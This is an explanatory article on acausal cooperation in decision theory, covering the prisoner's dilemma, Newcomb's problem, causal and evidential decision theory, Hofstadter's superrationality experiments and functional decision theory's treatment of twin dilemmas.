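# Acausal cooperation through shared decision procedures: superrationality, functional decision theory and the risk of exploitation

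## What is the problem, and what is being proposed?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot talk, sign a contract or do anything else that would change what the other does. Some philosophers and decision theorists hold that cooperating can still be rational if the agents reason alike or predict each other well. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Its main example comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

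### The standard game

The example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested accomplices in separate cells, each deciding alone whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The game can be written as a table in which two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess). Each entry gives Row's payoff first.

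| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers represent everything a player cares about. If Row cares what happens to Column, her numbers already include that, so kindness does not resolve the dilemma. If she were kind enough to prefer both players getting 3 to getting 5 herself, her numbers would be different and she would be playing a different game.

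If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting leaves her better off either way, so she does not have to guess his choice. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. To reason this way, Row needs to know only her own payoffs, and does not have to know what Column wants or assume that he is rational.

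Column is in the same position, so he defects too, and each gets 1. If both had ignored the argument, each would have received 3. But a player who switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

People often escape such situations by ordinary means. If they will meet again, each can punish a defection in later rounds. If others are watching, a defector loses future partners. A contract can change the payoffs. If a court fines every defector 3, a lone defector ends with 2 and mutual defectors with −2 each, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Letting one player move first does not help. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who is helped first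 gains nothing by returning the help. The other foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

Repetition, reputation and contracts all discourage defection by attaching a later or outside penalty to it. They matter a great deal in practice, but they would obscure the question here, which is whether similar reasoning alone gives a reason to cooperate. The question therefore concerns a one-shot game, meaning a single round with no future meetings, audience or enforcement. The distinction between single and repeated play dates from the game's beginnings. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report on the experiment, pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round.

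### Newcomb's problem

A second puzzle shows how likeness might matter even in a single round. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick imagined a being that has often predicted people's choices and, so far as anyone knows, has never been wrong. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The chooser knows all of this.

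| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dominance favours taking both boxes, because the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there. But if the being is right 99 times in 100, people who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. People who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

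Both calculations are correct, but they depend on different views of what a chooser should mean by "if I take one box". The being has already left by the time the choice is made, so the choice does not cause the million to be there, but it is strong evidence about whether the million is there. Similarly, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

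Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Each can be written as a weighted average. Let A be an act, let the S's be the possible states of the world that the agent has no power to affect, and let U(A, S) be the value of doing A in state S:

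- CDT: value of A = sum over S of P(S) × U(A, S)
- EDT: value of A = sum over S of P(S given A) × U(A, S)

A causal decision theorist assigns some probability p to the $1,000,000 being in the box and uses the same p for both acts. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An evidential decision theorist uses the probability conditional on each act, and so takes one box.

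The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is "two Newcomb problems side by side", one for each prisoner. He reasoned that a good way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch what it does, and that another person in the same predicament is a rough replica. So for Row, a large prize that depends on Column's choice poses the same kind of problem as one that depends on a prediction of Row's own choice. The replica need not be a good one. Lewis showed that, with Newcomb's sums of money, CDT and EDT recommend different choices once the predictor's average reliability passes 50.05 per cent, barely better than chance.

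Suppose that in the standard game Row is 90 per cent confident that Column will make the same choice as she does, whichever she makes. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so she cooperates. Under CDT, she must use the same probability p that Column cooperates for both acts. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is higher for every p, so she defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious".

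The link between Row's choice and Column's is called *acausal* because the choices depend on each other though neither causes the other. This is consistent with physics. If two agents think alike, there will be an ordinary explanation, such as a shared education or one program copied onto two machines. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) proposed the name "quasi-causing". In his example, someone who has an exact double in the other half of the universe and wants a bird killed there need only throw a stone here, because the double will throw one too. Leslie granted that this is not true causation but thought it just as good for getting things done.

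Leslie was building on Lewis's reasoning, but Lewis rejected the conclusion. He would defect however certain he was that his partner would decide as he did, because his own choice would not affect his partner's. One-boxers' standard taunt to people who reason this way is "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answered that he never had a choice about having a million, since the predictor had reserved it for the irrational. He conceded that this would not persuade a one-boxer and called the matter a standoff.

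*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) challenges causal decision theory (CDT) with a case in which someone who follows it loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who takes a box therefore finds $3 only 25% of the time and loses 25 cents on average. But a causal decision theorist reasons that his choice cannot affect the contents, and that at least one box must contain $3 because the seller cannot have predicted that he would take both. He must therefore think at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of containing $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him. So he buys a box, even though he could have declined at no cost.

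Defenders of CDT can answer that no seller could predict them well enough, or that they would choose by tossing a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller need only predict slightly better than chance, and that she can leave both boxes empty if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Their case undercuts the idea that CDT is the safe choice for an agent whom others can predict, though it does not prove that Row should cooperate.

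### The proposal

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory explains, causal decision theorists can agree that a person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will respond to that disposition. They can still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational, since whether an act is rational is a separate question from whether it is rational to be disposed to perform it.

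A decision procedure is the rule or computation an agent uses to turn a description of its situation into a choice. The proposal is that an agent should adopt a procedure that cooperates with agents who may reason the same way. The agent accepts that some of them will exploit it, because it expects this procedure to bring more cooperation overall than one that defects.

Several lines of thought lead to acausal cooperation. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld reports the argument that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent to make the opponent more likely to cooperate. He traces the argument to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter's idea of superrationality is that rational players in a symmetric game should expect to reach the same answer, and so should choose the answer that is best when all give it. Functional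 decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose the output of one's decision procedure that gives the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which compares FDT with causal and evidential decision theory, the FDT agent cooperates with her twin because the twin is running nearly the same algorithm and would defect if she did. The moral philosopher David Gauthier held an older, related view. On Mintoff's reading, Gauthier thought cooperation rational when others are sufficiently disposed to cooperate and know enough about how each is disposed to behave.

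As stated, these arguments apply when the agent has good reason to believe that her partners are similar to her or have goodwill. The proposal extends the arguments to partners she is unsure about, which introduces the risk of exploitation.

Suppose Row meets ten strangers, once each. Eight reason as she does, and two always defect. If her procedure cooperates, she gets 3 points from each of the eight and nothing from the other two, for a total of 24. If it defects, the eight who reason like her defect too, and she gets 1 point from each of the ten strangers, for a total of 10. Cooperating gains her 16 points with the eight and loses her 2 with the defectors, so she ends up 14 points ahead.

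But suppose the eight would have cooperated anyway, out of habit. Defecting would then have earned her 5 from each of them and 1 from each of the others, a total of 42, which is 18 more than she earned by cooperating. Whether her cooperative procedure benefits her therefore depends on whether the eight would have chosen differently had her procedure been different.

If an agent adopts a cooperative procedure, this could make others more likely to cooperate in two different senses. First, they may be able to see or predict her procedure and treat her accordingly. Her choice of procedure then affects what they do, so a causal decision theorist can recommend adopting a cooperative one in advance. Second, they may know nothing about her but share her way of thinking. Her cooperation is then only evidence of theirs, and a causal decision theorist will see no reason for it. An argument that works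 for visible dispositions therefore does not automatically apply to strangers who merely think alike.

### Exploitation and extortion

An agent with a cooperative procedure may look like an easy mark. There are in fact two dangers, which people often run together.

A player is exploited when they cooperate and the other player defects, leaving them with the lone cooperator's payoff. If Row cooperates and Column defects, she gets 0 when she could have had 1 by defecting. Column can do this without any cunning, since the dominance argument gives him a reason to defect against anyone. The danger is greatest for an agent that cooperates regardless of whom it is playing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, a computer program that always cooperates earns only the lone cooperator's payoff against programs that recognise that it always cooperates. A program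 that always defects has limited success too, because it earns only the mutual-defection payoff against its own copies.

Extortion is gaining a concession by threatening a harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict if threats never worked. The standard game contains no threats, so extortion needs a different example. Suppose Row has 3. Column demands 2 of it and threatens to destroy all 3 if she refuses, though doing so would lose him 1. Once he has made the threat, giving in looks better to Row, because she would keep 1 instead of risking everything. But Column has a reason to threaten her only if he expects her to give in. If he can predict that she would refuse, he gains nothing by making the threat and would lose 1 by carrying it out, so he doesn't make it and she keeps her 3.

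Row can protect herself against exploitation by becoming a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only with those she expects to cooperate with her. This does nothing to stop a threatener, and it may help him, because he can more easily influence an agent who fits her choices closely to what others will do. A firm, predictable refusal to give in to threats protects her against extortion, but it doesn't help if she cooperates with a stranger who defects. The possible losses also differ. In the standard game, Row loses at most 1 point by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting herself, whereas a threatener can choose any harm he has the means to inflict.

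## Why would players who think alike cooperate, and how alike must they be?

The argument that like-minded players should cooperate is older than Hofstadter's name for it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 but did not press it hard and later supported a different solution. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977 and again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he claimed that cooperation is the rational choice "under certain conditions". The argument reached a much larger audience in June 1983 through a *Scientific American* column that Hofstadter (1985) reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*.

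### The symmetry argument

In the standard game the argument runs as follows.

1. Both players are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.
2. The game looks the same from both sides, so both players face the same problem.
3. Each player decides by reasoning alone, and reasoning gives one right answer to one problem.
4. So both players will give the same answer, and only two outcomes are possible: 3 each or 1 each.
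5. Each player prefers 3 to 1.
6. So each should cooperate.

Howard compares the players to two good students working on the same arithmetic problem. In Hofstadter's version, a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither influences the other.

Row needed to know only her own payoffs to see that defection dominates, but the first premise requires her to know also how Column reasons and what he believes about her reasoning. Hofstadter's definition includes this requirement, since superrational players take into account that they are in a group of superrational players. It implies nothing about how to play against anyone else.

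The third premise is easier to doubt. Hofstadter defends it by arguing that a valid argument must compel every rational thinker, since otherwise reasoning would be a matter of taste. This is convincing for long division, but less so for problems where competent people disagree about what rationality requires. A causal and an evidential decision theorist, for example, could satisfy the first two premises and still give different answers.

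### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends. He wrote to each asking for a single choice, C or D, which he would play against the choices of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* paid the standard game's payoffs in dollars. Each friend would get $57 (19 × $3) if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter asked the friends to make as much money as they could for themselves, without trying to beat the others, and not to consult anyone.

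Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator earned $3 from each of the other five, or $15. Each defector earned $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, or $43. If everyone had cooperated, each player would have earned $57, which is $14 more than the defectors got.

Several of the defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to a pair of buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating and found none, because his choice would not affect what anyone else did. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in repeated play, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The writer Martin Gardner got caught in an endless regress of guesses about others' guesses, and defected with regret.

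The cooperators gave little support to Hofstadter's theory either, and he complained that people were giving the right answer for the wrong reasons. Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than be the swindler. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Scott Buresh came closest to the symmetry argument. He assumed that everyone would go through the same mental process as he had. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating in such a group, so he defected. He had used his own wavering to predict what the others would do, but he didn't take into account that if they thought like him, they would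 also do the final calculation.

The experiment shows that bright people seldom arrive at the symmetry argument unprompted, but it is poor evidence about whether the argument is sound. The players were Hofstadter's friends, and his letter told them that they were all about equally bright, but not that everyone would decide by reason alone. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying so. Without it, his friends were not in the situation that the first premise describes, and those who expected most of the others to defect were right.

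### The Platonia dilemma and the Luring Lottery

In some games, players who all do the same thing are certain to lose. One is Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which an oil trillionaire writes to twenty people, offering $1 billion to anyone who replies by telegram, provided that exactly one person does. The telegram is free, and the players may not contact one another or share the prize afterwards. Nobody wins if all twenty reply or if none do. By ordinary reasoning all twenty reply, because replying can never hurt a player and might make her rich.

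Players who reason alike therefore need a shared rule that leads them to act differently. The solution is for each to roll a die in private. Suppose each replies with probability p. A given player wins if she replies and the other nineteen do not, which has probability

p × (1 − p)^19.

The derivative of this expression is (1 − p)^18 × (1 − 20p), which is positive when p is below 1/20 and negative above it. Each player's chance of winning is therefore highest at p = 1/20, so each should roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one person replies is then (19/20)^19, or about 38 per cent. Each player has about a 1.9 per cent chance of the billion, worth about $19 million on average. With N players the best probability is 1/N, and as N grows the chance that somebody wins falls towards 1/e, just under 37 per cent.

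Superrational players share a decision procedure, but it can lead them to act differently, as when each rolls a die to decide whether to reply. Hofstadter argues that a player who would reply even after losing the roll, because she has nothing to lose, never really decided to abide by the die. Her actual rule is "always reply", and if the others are like her, it is their rule too.

Choosing at random does not help superrational players in the standard game. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + 3p − p². This is highest at p = 1, so they cooperate for certain. If a lone defector received 10 instead of 5, each player would expect 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Superrational players would then cooperate with probability 2/3 and expect about 3.67 each, more than the 3 from certain cooperation.

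Hofstadter ended the June column with a real game, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number of entries on a postcard. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully enough to think the problem through. He calculated that the best plan for that many players was for each to roll a die with about 6,667 sides and send one entry if the right face came up. The average prize would then have been nearly $520,000.

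Of the more than 2,000 postcards that arrived, 1,133 were for one entry. Those alone would have cut the prize to about $880. Thirty-three were for a million entries, nine for a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) and fourteen for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Other entrants filled their cards with exclamation marks, for repeated factorials, or with definitions from mathematical logic. Hofstadter could not work out which number was the largest, but it didn't matter because the prize was effectively zero.

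He had expected this. The result is less damning than it looks, though, because anyone who followed his advice would almost certainly have rolled the wrong face and sent nothing. A few readers wrote to say they had done so. We therefore can't tell from the postcards how many people reasoned superrationally, but a single postcard with a googolplex on it was enough to spoil the result.

### How alike is alike enough?

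Hofstadter's ideal players are certain to match, but a real player can at best think it likely. Let p be the probability that Column makes the same choice as Row, whichever she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 3 when they match and 0 when they don't, so cooperating is worth 3p. If she defects, she gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, so defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperation is better when

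3p > 5 − 4p, that is, when p > 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

For the general formula, let T be the payoff of a lone defector, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff of a lone cooperator. Cooperation is better when

p > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

T − S is the gap between the two players' payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects, and R − P is what each gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. In any prisoner's dilemma T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half, though it can be very close to it. With Newcomb's sums of money, the formula gives Lewis's 50.05 per cent. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma Paradox*, uses prison terms of 0, 1, 5 and 10 years, which also give a threshold of 5/7.

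A single figure for p can mislead, because it assumes that Column is as likely to match a cooperator as a defector. Let a be the probability that he cooperates if Row does, and b the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Row then expects 3a from cooperating and 1 + 4b from defecting, so cooperating is better only if a exceeds (1 + 4b)/3. If Column would cooperate with a defecting Row half the time or more, no value of a is high enough. The argument therefore requires Row's choice to make a substantial difference to what she should expect of Column, however often he cooperates overall.

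Another way to measure likeness is to ask how probable it is that the two choices are tied together at all. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* works this out. Suppose the choices are tied with probability t, so that the players certainly match. Otherwise Column decides independently and cooperates with probability g. In the standard game, Row should cooperate when

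t > (1 + g) / (3 + g).

The threshold for t is 1/3 if an untied Column would always defect and 1/2 if he would always cooperate. It is higher for the cooperative Column because defecting gains Row 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. These thresholds are much lower than 5/7 because 5/7 is the total probability of a match, which includes matches by luck. If an untied Column is as likely to cooperate as to defect, Row needs t to exceed 3/7. At that threshold, Column also matches her by luck in half of the remaining 4/7 of cases, which brings the total probability of a match to 5/7.

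### Does one player's answer settle the other's?

All these calculations let Row's estimate of Column's choice vary with her own, which Collins thinks is the mistake. Suppose the symmetry argument has persuaded both prisoners to stay silent. Either could now save a year in prison by confessing instead, and because the two choices are separate and causally independent events, the other would not switch as well. This argument, a more careful version of Nagel's reason for defecting, leads Collins to conclude that the 71 per cent threshold rests on a false assumption.

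Hofstadter's reply was to imagine that the other players' answers to the division problem are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A player who has written 49 checks her working, finds a mistake and changes her answer to 39. This changes what she expects the envelopes to contain, but she doesn't imagine that the figures inside have changed. Her choice between C and D works the same way. If she finds a compelling reason to switch to D at the last moment, she should expect the others to have found it too.

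This reply deals with the charge of magical thinking and shows that a player who is sure of the likeness cannot expect to collect the lone defector's 5, but it does not show that she should cooperate. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, wants to defend cooperation in a single round, yet still finds the argument "too quick". Likeness rules out the two lopsided outcomes, but the players could still get either 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. To conclude that she should cooperate, Row has to compare these two outcomes as though her choice selected between them. Causal decision theorists reject that comparison because they hold Column's choice fixed. The symmetry argument therefore requires a view about how to evaluate one's options, in addition to likeness.

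According to Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Row has to believe that Column will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Given that belief, cooperating is rational in the ordinary sense of being the best choice by her own beliefs and preferences. This standard is easy to meet. Bonanno points out that the followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011, also met it when they sold their homes to spread the news. The dispute is about whether Row's belief is reasonable.

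Critics object that Row's belief implies that changing her mind would change Column's. Bonanno finds nothing illogical in this belief. He distinguishes considering an option that is still open ("If I leave at four, I will miss the traffic") from talking afterwards about a choice one did not make ("If I had left at four, I would have missed the traffic"). Row can hold her belief in the first way while she is still deliberating. She then has no earlier decision to switch from, and she makes no claim about what Column would have done had she chosen otherwise.

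That makes the belief coherent, but evidence has to settle whether it is true of a particular Column. Causal decision theorists also argue that even true predictions of this kind are the wrong guide to action.

### Opponents who reason differently

The game theorist Ken Binmore raised a more practical objection in 1987, which LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) quote in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. He argued that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He compared a player who can't do this to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if only his opponents had played correctly. Binmore regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

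The objection succeeds against a player who always cooperates, or who assumes that everyone else reasons as he does, but superrationality requires neither. If Row knows that Column reasons differently, the premises of the symmetry argument fail and she can defect, even if he always cooperates. But it is hard for her to find out how he reasons. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to check, but Hofstadter's friends had little evidence beyond being told that the others were bright.

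A reader posting as orthonormal, in a comment on gwern's *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012), suggested how to play in a mixed group. A player should estimate how many of the others are reasoning in this reflexive way and treat her choice as a choice for that block alone. Hofstadter's game can be worked out on this basis. Suppose k of the twenty players, including her, form the block, m others cooperate whatever happens, and the rest defect. If the block cooperates, she gets $3 from each of its other k − 1 members and from each of the m cooperators. If the block defects, she gets $5 from each of the m cooperators and $1 from everyone else. Cooperating is better when

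3(k − 1) > 19 + m.

If everyone outside the block defects, a block of eight is large enough, since its members get $21 each by cooperating and $19 by defecting. If six outsiders always cooperate, the block needs ten members, because defecting against those six earns more than cooperating with them. Orthonormal concluded that defecting had been correct in 1983, since none of Hofstadter's friends was thinking this way.

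Oesterheld took the opposite view in reply to the comment. Someone who meets the problem for the first time has only her own reasoning as evidence of how others approach it, so she should learn a great deal about their choices from her own. A person who has read surveys and experiments on the subject learns much less from her own choice.

Suppose a player thinks the share of people like her who would cooperate is equally likely to be anything from none to all. By Laplace's rule of succession, observing one cooperator raises the expected share to 2/3, and observing one defector lowers it to 1/3. If her own choice is the observation, she should expect any other player to match her with probability 2/3, just short of the 5/7 needed to justify cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2 points per game and defecting about 2.33, so she should still defect. To justify cooperating, she would need some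 prior reason to think that a large majority of people like her tend to make the same choice. Hofstadter's claim that reason has only one answer is the extreme case, in which everybody chooses the same way.

Players who think alike can also share doubts. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, devised a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obviously right, even without an unusual theory, because no one gains by being the only person to push. But a player may worry that someone else will waver, which makes her waver too, and if the others are like her, they are all doing the same. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". Clever players may do worse here than slower ones, because they see the danger sooner. If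 the others decide independently, holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to hold back.

### When the game is not symmetric

In most real dealings, the players have different options or different payoffs. It is then unclear what giving "the same answer" would mean, so Hofstadter's argument doesn't apply.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) assumes that players predict each other perfectly, instead of assuming that they think alike. Each player correctly foresees the other's choice, and would also have foreseen any other choice the other might have made. Fourny's method first finds the payoff that each player can guarantee herself, which is the best of her worst cases. It then eliminates every outcome that gives either player less than her guaranteed payoff, and repeats the process with the remaining outcomes until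 at most one is left.

In the standard game, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. This rules out the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. In the two that remain, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so each can now guarantee 3 by cooperating. This rules out mutual defection, leaving only mutual cooperation.

The same procedure works in one of Fourny's asymmetric games, where each entry again gives Row's payoff first.

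| | Column plays left | Column plays centre | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Row plays middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Row plays bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium in definite choices is bottom and right, which gives Row 5 and Column 6. Row can guarantee 5 by playing bottom, and Column can guarantee 3 by playing right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Of these, top and left each lead only to (6, 8), so Row can now guarantee 6 by playing top and Column can guarantee 8 by playing left. Only (6, 8) meets both new guarantees, and both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

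Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives, that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off, and that it matches Hofstadter's answer in symmetric games. The method excludes games in which a player is indifferent between two outcomes, and in some games it eliminates every outcome. It also requires players to place a great deal of trust in prediction. Fourny notes that players will reach the surviving outcome if both merely believe that they predict each other perfectly. But if only Column believes this, he plays left, and a conventional Row who expects him to do so plays bottom, which gives her 7 and him 0.

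Spohn needs neither symmetry nor perfect prediction. He proposes an alternative to the Nash equilibrium, called a dependency equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be correlated. The joint probabilities must make every choice that a player might make best for her, given what that choice indicates about the other player. Suppose both players in the standard game cooperate half the time and match each other with probability exactly 5/7, the threshold for cooperation. Cooperating and defecting then both have an expected payoff of 15/7, so neither player has reason to favour one over the other, and the joint probabilities form a dependency equilibrium.

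Spohn proves that any pair of definite choices qualifies if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies in the standard game, and so does (6, 8) in Fourny's. But every Nash equilibrium also qualifies, including mutual defection. Spohn's method thus leaves several outcomes, whereas Fourny's selects at most one. Under Spohn's, rational players may cooperate but don't have to.

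Spohn set the idea aside for years because it seemed to imply a nonsensical causal loop in which each choice depends on the other. He eventually answered that both choices may have a common cause in the circumstances that shaped the two players' deliberations. The players can preserve this connection and cooperate, or break it and defect. He only sketches this defence, and the players' freedom to break the connection poses a difficulty. If Row can break it without affecting what Column does, the dominance argument gives her a reason to do so.

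## How does functional decision theory justify cooperation, and is the justification sound?

The symmetry argument shows that players who reason alike will get either 3 each or 1 each, but Row needs a further reason to compare these outcomes as though her choice selected between them. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to give one. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the same function also determines Column's choice, its output settles what both players do, so Row should take both choices into account.

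### Subjunctive dependence

If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048, neither affects the other. But anyone who sees one display 7336 can be almost sure that the other does too, because only a fault could make them differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function.

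Two things can match without subjunctive dependence. If two calculators both happen to be pink, the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a clerk who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else. But subjunctive dependence requires neither a causal link nor a shared history. If aliens discovered arithmetic for themselves and built a calculator, it would give the same answer to a sum as one on Earth. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the results as identical "for logical rather than causal reasons".

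Newcomb's predictor is a similar case. If she predicts by accurately modelling the chooser's reasoning, her prediction and the choice depend on the same function, much as the answers of two differently designed calculators do. If her model is less accurate, the dependence is weaker but still present.

### The formula

An agent who follows FDT chooses as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = the output a that maximises E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

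- a is a possible output of her procedure, such as "cooperate".
- V is the value of the outcome to her, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.
- P is the set of probabilities she assigns to how things are.
- G is a graph, a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. Its arrows can start from the results of computations as well as from ordinary causes.
- x is what she has observed.
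- do( ) is an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that the arrows from that variable lead to, and leaves the rest alone.

Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for her procedure's output. She can refer to that output before she knows what it is, just as she can refer to the product of two large numbers before multiplying them, so the formula is not harmfully circular.

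Two older theories have similar formulas. Causal decision theory (CDT) maximises E[ V | do(act = a), x ], and evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises E[ V | act = a, x ]. An agent who follows CDT imagines a different act and its effects, while one who follows FDT imagines a different output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on that output, including what other people do if they run the same procedure.

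### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Column is Row's exact twin. He has the same decision procedure and information, and both players know this. They sit in separate rooms and play the standard game.

Under CDT, Row uses the same probability p that her twin will cooperate when evaluating either act, so defecting has an expected payoff 1 + p higher than cooperating. Her twin does the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 each.

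Under EDT, she considers what she could infer from each act. She cooperates because she can then be certain that her twin does too, which is worth 3, whereas if she defected, she could be certain that he defects, which is worth 1.

Under FDT, she considers what would happen if she set the output of the shared procedure to each option. Setting it to "cooperate" would make both her and her twin cooperate, and she would get 3. Setting it to "defect" would make both defect, and she would get 1, so she cooperates.

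EDT and FDT give the same numbers here, but they can disagree when the players' choices match for some other reason. Suppose Column is a stranger whom an organiser has paired with Row because both carry the same version of a gene that affects how cooperative people are. In 90 per cent of past pairs, both players made the same choice. If Row follows EDT and takes this record at face value, she cooperates, as she would with any partner who is 90 per cent likely to match her. If she follows FDT, she reasons that a different output from her procedure would not change Column's gene, so she holds the probability that he cooperates fixed, as in CDT, and defects.

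This case is modelled on the *smoking lesion*, a standard objection to EDT. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. EDT seems to advise people who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Defenders of EDT answer that a person can usually notice her own inclinations, and that once she has, her final choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence here. They also call the problem badly confused, since nobody in a population that followed EDT would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Their argument against EDT relies instead on a blackmail problem.

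### When FDT recommends defecting

Under FDT, Row should defect if Column's choice doesn't depend on the output of her procedure. This is the case if Column tosses a coin, or cooperates with everybody out of habit. Row then uses the same p for both of her options, and defecting is again better by 1 + p. Yudkowsky and Soares show that all three theories agree whenever an agent's act is correlated only with things that the act causes.

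| Column is | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's exact twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| A stranger who shares only a gene with her | Defect | Cooperate, unless she already knows her own inclination | Defect |
| A person who always cooperates | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| A person who tosses a coin | Defect | Defect | Defect |

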